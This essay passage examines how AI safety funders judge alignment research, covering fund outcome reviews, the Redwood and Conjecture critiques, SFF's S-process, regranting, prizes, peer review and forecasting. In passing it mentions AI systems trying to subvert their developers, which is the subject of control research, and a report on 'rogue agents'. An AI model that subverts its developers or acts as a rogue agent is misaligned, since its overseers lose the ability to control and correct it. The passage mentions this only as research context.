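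| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven grants met or exceeded expectations. The success rate is 48% if the six grants with unknown outcomes all failed, 65% if they are left out, and 74% if they all succeeded. The lowest figure is probably too low, because Sempere followed up on some of the grantees he couldn't find online and learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The grants with unknown outcomes were larger than average and made up 36% of the money.

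Sempere himself put the success rate at 30% to 40%, below the lowest of these figures. He presumably had a stricter standard for success, but he didn't explain the difference. He found the rate disappointing at first, then added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

The results are weak evidence of whether the fund could judge research. Many of the grants paid for something else, including a series of educational videos and a community centre in Moscow. Robert Miles's videos on alignment counted as more successful than expected because their average audience had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000 views, but Sempere noted that nobody knew whether they had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. He was measuring output against expectations, so a grant that was unlikely to succeed could meet low expectations without doing anything for safety.

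He also had no comparison group. Showing that the fund chose better than chance would require knowing what happened to the applicants it rejected, preferably those just below the threshold. If half of them had done equally good work with other money, a 65% success rate would mostly reflect a strong pool of applicants. His most useful finding for a funder is that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. That supports the managers' reliance on track records, but it is less useful for judging newcomers.

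In 2023 the fund's managers said they were working on retrospective evaluations, particularly of training grants. They hoped to involve outside groups and expected to publish the results eventually. There is no sign that the fund published them before it closed. Outsiders would have struggled to do the evaluations themselves, because Bergal had stopped requiring detailed payout reports and let grantees opt out of public reporting. She thought making more good grants mattered more than explaining them. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees who had received $1.41 million in total opted out.

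In 2024 *Review of past grants* looked back at several grants, including $100,000 for a video game, and complained that donors expected analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's. Someone from Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Lightcone Commons, replied that donors should not expect this, because most software start-ups produce nothing and $100,000 would pay a competent engineer for perhaps two to five months. The reply is a fair defence of any single failure, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the whole fund, because a high failure rate is acceptable only if the successes make up for it.

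Bergal named seven grants she thought had been "great", including ones for a forecasting platform, a podcast, Miles's videos and a training programme for alignment researchers. Only one, to Vanessa Kosoy, was clearly for alignment theory. MIRI had included an earlier draft by Kosoy among the five results it sent to Open Philanthropy in 2016, and that draft had received very mixed reviews. The LTFF may have seen more in her research than those reviewers did, or it may just have asked different people.

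Donors who could not assess the grants could consult someone who assesses funds. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and advises them where, recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023). That year it also evaluated a similar fund run by Longview Philanthropy, reading public statements and some private material, including the reasoning behind a selection of grants. Such a review can catch careless reasoning or badly managed conflicts of interest, but it can't show that the grants reduced any risk.

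When Giving What We Can approached eight evaluators in 2026, only one was ready for assessment. Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. According to its *Effective Altruism Funds*, it still lets people donate to the new fund through its site because it generally thinks specialised grantmakers are the best route for donors in a fast-moving field where impact is hard to measure. This reason for delegating to a specialist applies regardless of how good the specialist is.

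### Redwood Research and Conjecture

Larger grants have attracted more hostile scrutiny. In 2023 anonymous writers using the name Omega published long critiques of two alignment organisations on the Effective Altruism Forum. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in 2021 that by Omega's count had received about $21 million, nearly all from Open Philanthropy. Omega argued that Redwood had produced too little for the money, had too few experienced machine-learning researchers and engaged too little with the wider field. The critique also described close ties between Redwood and Open Philanthropy, including that an Open Philanthropy chief executive sat on Redwood's board.

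If the charges were right, Open Philanthropy had paid too much for an inexperienced team and was too close to it to notice. The ties don't prove this, since in a field this small, a funder who knows nobody at an organisation may also know little about its work. But the ties made it harder for others to treat the continued funding as evidence of quality. Omega's anonymity likewise made the criticism harder to assess, because readers couldn't check the critics' expertise or interests.

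Conjecture, a London company, had raised its money mainly from private investors. Omega judged most of its published research to be weak and thought it had grown too quickly. Conjecture was already turning to a new agenda of building AI systems that reason in ways people can follow, so its early papers were an imperfect guide to its later work. It has since had much less influence on technical research than Redwood, and its co-founder Connor Leahy is now better known for campaigning against the development of superintelligence.

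Redwood also changed direction. It is now best known for its research on AI control, which means getting useful work from AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their developers. Most of that research came after the critique. Open Philanthropy may therefore have been right to back the team, even if Omega was right that Redwood's first two years were poor value. A funder that judged Redwood only by its early papers could have stopped funding it shortly before its most influential work.

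## Spreading the decision among more judges

Redwood had received nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, so it might not have survived to do its best work if Open Philanthropy had lost faith in it in 2023. Many AI safety groups still depend on the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists about $566 million of AI safety giving for 2025, of which $409 million (72%) came from Coefficient Giving. The total covers policy and training as well as alignment research, and counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving's share may fall to about half in 2026 because other funders expect to give much more.

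Different funds can get their money from the same donors. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn is providing the rest, and both men are paying for the first round of Lightcone Commons.

Funders also share judges. Nate Soares of MIRI and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated applications for SFF in 2025 and for Lightcone Commons in 2026. Lightcone's other evaluators include Oliver Habryka, who made many of the LTFF's grants, and Lowe Lundin, who runs the LTFF's successor. People who read the same forums and ask the same friends for references tend to make the same mistakes.

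Adding judges reduces error less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each judge's estimate of a project's value is typically off by 10 points. The typical error of an average of *n* judges is 10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Six judges with unrelated errors would cut the typical error to about 4 points. With a correlation of 0.5, six judges would cut it only to 7.6, and adding more could not bring it below 7.1.

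In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, argues that clever people in separate organisations will cover each other's blind spots better than the same people in one office. He also worries about dependence. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He runs a fund himself and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

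But a few informed funders may still choose better than many uninformed ones. In the example above, a single judge with a typical error of 7 would do better than any number of the less accurate judges whose mistakes are correlated. Lewars concedes that new foundations would probably choose worse at first, and might hire people with the same views anyway. He also takes seriously the unilateralist's curse, where several funders can each act alone, so a harmful project gets funded if even the most optimistic one backs it. If each of ten independent funders has a 5% chance of wrongly backing such a project, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

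By the same arithmetic, having more funders helps good ideas that most people dislike. If each of the ten funders has a 20% chance of seeing the merit in a strange but valuable proposal, the chance that at least one does is about 89%. Bad alignment theory usually does little harm beyond wasting money, so alignment theory seems better suited to many independent funders than political campaigning, for example.

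New donors may soon appear. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. These donors would reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz but increase its exposure to the share prices of the companies whose systems many grantees study. They may also ask the existing grantmakers for advice.

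### The S-process

SFF's method, the S-process, lets the evaluator most enthusiastic about an applicant decide, rather than seeking a consensus. For each applicant, each evaluator, whom SFF calls a recommender, enters into the software the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value falls in between. The recommenders then discuss the applications they disagree about and revise their figures.

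The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much money to entrust to each. The software then hands out the money in steps, typically of $1,000. At each step, it uses the funder's curves to choose a recommender and that recommender's curves to choose an applicant. Everyone then places less value on giving that applicant another dollar. The funder can adjust the final amounts or make grants that did not come out of the process.

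Suppose two recommenders, Ruth and Sam, have $60,000 to divide between a theorist and a laboratory, and the funder trusts them equally. Ruth values the theorist's first dollar at 10 and the laboratory's at 6. Sam thinks the theorist's work is worthless and values the laboratory's first dollar at 10. The value of each additional dollar falls linearly, reaching zero when a recipient has $100,000.

Ruth gives her first $1,000 to the theorist, and Sam gives his to the laboratory. After 30 turns each, Ruth still values the theorist's next dollar at 7. She values the laboratory's at only 4.2 because Sam has already given it $30,000, so she never switches, and each applicant gets $30,000. If the funder had let Sam direct twice as much money as Ruth, the theorist would have got $20,000 and the laboratory $40,000.

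Averaging the two recommenders' values before handing out the money would have given the theorist only about $14,000. The S-process therefore protects a proposal that one judge loves and another dismisses. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) states that this is intended and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion.

SFF also gives some weight to the average, through a simulated recommender that uses the mean of everyone's curves. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), this recommender directed $3.6 million of the $34.3 million recommended that year. The two methods favour different applicants. FAR AI, a research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated recommender. MIRI got nothing from it, but received $1,561,000 from the Freedom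 Track, a panel of three, and $46,000 from the Main Track, a panel of six.

The panels may have disagreed about MIRI less than their grants suggest. Two of the Main Track's recommenders, Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI, and recommenders can't fund organisations they have a conflict of interest with. The other four may have thought fairly well of MIRI and still given it little, because the Freedom Track's money made theirs less valuable. MIRI had also turned to policy by then, so the grant was hardly a judgment of its mathematics. The panels were closer on the Eisenstat Research Program, which works on alignment theory. The Main Track gave it $251,000 and the Freedom Track gave it $195,000.

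Applicants can also exploit the process. A recommender from a 2021 round, which distributed $9.6 million, noticed that applicants could get more by asking for more. If the value of each extra dollar falls in a straight line and an applicant can use only $200,000, that value has halved by $100,000. If the applicant makes a plausible case for $400,000, it halves only at $200,000, so the software gives them more. Judges with separate curves can also share most of their assumptions, and the same recommender thought that reputations and relationships within effective altruism, the movement many of these funders come from, had shaped the results.

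The process has become harder to run as it has grown. SFF recommended 115 grants in its main 2026 round, and the head of the company that runs the process acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The final list also depends on more than evaluators' opinions of the research. In October 2026, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable.

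Nobody seems to have checked whether the S-process picks better research than a committee would. A researcher could use SFF's records to compare the achievements of grantees who had one keen supporter with those of grantees whom several recommenders liked moderately. If the grantees with one keen supporter produced more of the large successes, that would be evidence for the method.

### Regranting

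Regranting goes further by giving each judge a separate budget. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran the largest experiment. Manifund started its own regranting programme in 2023. Lightspeed Grants, which ran the same year, also aimed to make quick grants to individuals and small projects, but it pooled its evaluators' judgements in a version of the S-process.

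| Programme | Judges | Money | Type of grant | Follow-up of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | More than 100 | About $31 million by mid-2022 | People and new projects in several causes | None before the fund collapsed |
| Manifund, 2023 to mid-2026 | 22 | $5.1 million in 331 grants | Mostly small, averaging about $15,000 | Selected successes |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | A small panel | $5 million available | Individuals and small organisations | No published review |

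FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned before anyone could learn much from their experiment. Some critics thought the established funders would have made many of the same grants. One defender replied that the regrantors had sought out people who would never have thought to apply. That is an advantage over waiting for applications, but reaching more people doesn't show that regrantors judge them better.

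Manifund's *Where regrantors give* publishes the regrantors' reasons for their grants, which are often candid. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, invited Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for very capable AI, to apply and gave it $200,000. Four other regrantors added $165,000 in the same month, so Forethought received about 18% of the money the programme gave out in a year. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research and said colleagues had heavily influenced his view of the group.

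Some of this money goes to theory. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 for research into how AI systems might deal with agents they can never contact. He said he had asked several people he trusted and heard only good things. Asking trusted people is a sensible way to judge an obscure subject, but the LTFF judged Wentworth the same way. If the 22 regrantors consult the same few experts, they do not provide 22 independent opinions.

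The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) now runs a larger scheme of this kind. About 40 people can approve quick "Speculation Grants" from budgets that total about $20 million, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. A Speculation Grant also guarantees that the S-process will consider the application, so one person's approval can lead to a much larger grant. In late 2023 SFF noted that Speculation Grants had already covered some of the money that Lightspeed recommended, so the two programmes had picked some of the same applicants. This may be because judges in both programmes recognised good work or because they knew the same people.

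Regranting is fast, and it records who chose each grant. After several years, a funder could compare regrantors' results and give more money to those who did better. Manifund does not seem to have published such a comparison, and with budgets this small, luck would account for much of the difference in results.

### Prizes

Prizes let judges look at the work before they pay. In early 2022 Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Alice could not solve in Wentworth's story. It received 197 entries. The judges tested each proposal by looking for a case in which it would fail. They awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000.

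The contest is a good example of how funders can judge theory. Other people can inspect a counterexample, so an entrant who loses can at least see why. But the Center also defined the problem and decided which counterexamples counted, so someone who thought the problem was misguided had little chance of winning. No entry solved the problem, and none of the winning ideas has become a standard method. The Center's research later moved towards formalising the informal arguments people use to explain a model's behaviour.

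The Inverse Scaling Prize, also launched in 2022, was for empirical work. The organisers wanted tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, since such tasks might reveal problems that would grow with the models. They offered up to $250,000 in prizes and received just under 100 entries. They gave 11 entries third prizes of $5,000, but decided that none deserved a first or second prize.

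A team at Google soon tested the 11 winning tasks on models trained with about five times as much computing power. Only four tasks still showed performance getting steadily worse with size. On six others, performance fell and then recovered in the largest models. The judges had read the original results correctly, and other researchers went on to use the tasks to study models, but the trend that made most of the winning tasks look worrying did not last. The organisers' caution about the larger prizes looks wise in hindsight. The whole episode took months, which is much faster feedback than a theorist usually gets.

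Prizes can't pay for the work in advance. In the Alignment Research Center's contest, 141 entrants won nothing. That is tolerable when an entry takes a week, but few people can spend three years on a definition in the hope of a prize. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off, therefore offers both grants and prizes. In 2026 it gave $132,000 in grants to eight of more than 100 applicants, and by the end of September it had paid another $75,000 in prizes for existing work.

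Funders who pay for past work know that it was done, but they still have to judge whether it matters. One alignment researcher raised this objection to a proposed market in which investors would back projects and later funders would reward the successful ones. He argued that without better feedback, the market would mostly show that one set of guesses agreed with another.

### Votes and expert panels

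Funders can also use other people's judgements for free. On the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, readers vote posts up or down, and established members' votes count for more. The score, called karma, appears within hours. It measures how much regular readers liked a post, so it rewards clear writing, familiar subjects and well-known authors as well as good ideas. A careful negative result that few people read will get a low score.

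The LessWrong Review is meant to correct for first impressions. Each year, forum members nominate, review and vote on posts that are at least a year old, when they know whether they still use the ideas. In the first review, of posts from 2018, voters ranked *Embedded Agents*, an introduction to MIRI's theoretical problems, among the very best. Open Philanthropy's advisers had been much less impressed by MIRI's theory in 2016. But the voters belong to a community that MIRI's co-founder helped to create, so the vote doesn't settle whether they or the advisers were right.

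Conference peer review has had a better test. In 2014 the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them. About 57% of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. If the committees had accepted the same proportion of papers at random, the figure would have been nearly 80%. The reviewers were therefore more consistent than chance, but still quite inconsistent.

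Both committees could share a prejudice, so consistent decisions aren't necessarily accurate. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme, later compared reviewers' scores with citations. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones. Citations are a crude measure, and the papers were on ordinary machine learning, where reviewers agree much more about standards than alignment theorists do. Still, this is stronger evidence of skill than any alignment funder has published.

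The UK AI Security Institute used a similar system for its Alignment Project. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, then shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60.

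If these reviewers resemble those at NeurIPS, they were probably better at removing weak applications than at choosing among the final 101. Requiring proposals to be actionable may also have hurt theorists whose questions were still vague, although the winners include projects in mathematics and economics. It's too early to judge the choices. The 41 shortlisted applicants who missed out would make a useful comparison group if the Institute followed their work too.

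Written criteria like these at least let outsiders see what a panel meant to reward. A former head of an AI policy group has urged AI safety funders to adopt scoring rubrics like the ones he used for homelessness services, which gave programmes points for housing their clients or enrolling them in health insurance. Such rubrics work well when there are results to count, but reviewers of alignment theory would have to rely on opinion to score relevance. A precise total could hide how uncertain they were.

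### Reviews written for donors

Some reviewers advise donors without controlling a fund. From 2016 to 2021, a writer using the name Larks published an annual survey of AI safety research and the organisations producing it. Larks read many papers and compared what each group had published with its budget. Donors could read the same papers and disagree with Larks's assessments.

This approach favours groups that publish. A group that keeps its work private, or spends two years on a hard problem before writing anything, looks unproductive. Larks was open about these limits, but a reader with $5,000 to give could hardly correct for them. The surveys also covered so many organisations that no single reader could have checked all the technical work in depth.

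Mowshowitz has published long guides to charities since 2024. They rely less on papers than on what he learned as an SFF recommender, including his impressions of the people involved. This gives him information that the public lacks. But his guides and SFF's grants partly reflect the same judgement. Neither reviewer seems to have tested whether donors who followed the advice did better than those who gave to the best-known groups.

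### Forecasting what a grant will achieve

A newer approach is to predict a grant's results and check the predictions later. In the summer of 2026 FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated how likely more than a dozen AI safety projects were to reach a stated goal with different amounts of funding. For Forethought, the goal is that two official documents from governments or leading AI companies cite its work as a basis for action by the end of 2028. Work published before August 2026 doesn't count.

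The forecasts include theorists. Success for Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, requires publishing something substantial and having somebody outside the project build on it or cite its results as a reason for funding. FutureSearch also considered what would happen without the grant, noting that Ruthenis had already raised about $52,000 elsewhere and that Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, had funding through 2026. Grantmakers are often vague about what would happen without their money, and writing down a probability for each level of funding forces them to be clear.

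Each project will be funded at only one level, so although FutureSearch can show over many projects that its probabilities were accurate for the amounts people received, that won't prove it was right about the difference the money made. To test that, a funder would have to choose at random among applicants it considers equally good, and also track what happens to those it turns down.

The goals also measure adoption, which is easier to observe than a reduction in risk. FutureSearch repeatedly lowered its estimates because governments and AI companies rarely formally credit outside researchers, even when using their work. A group whose report appeared in two policy documents would count as a success even if the policies did nothing, and a theorist whose idea first proves useful in 2030 would count as a failure.
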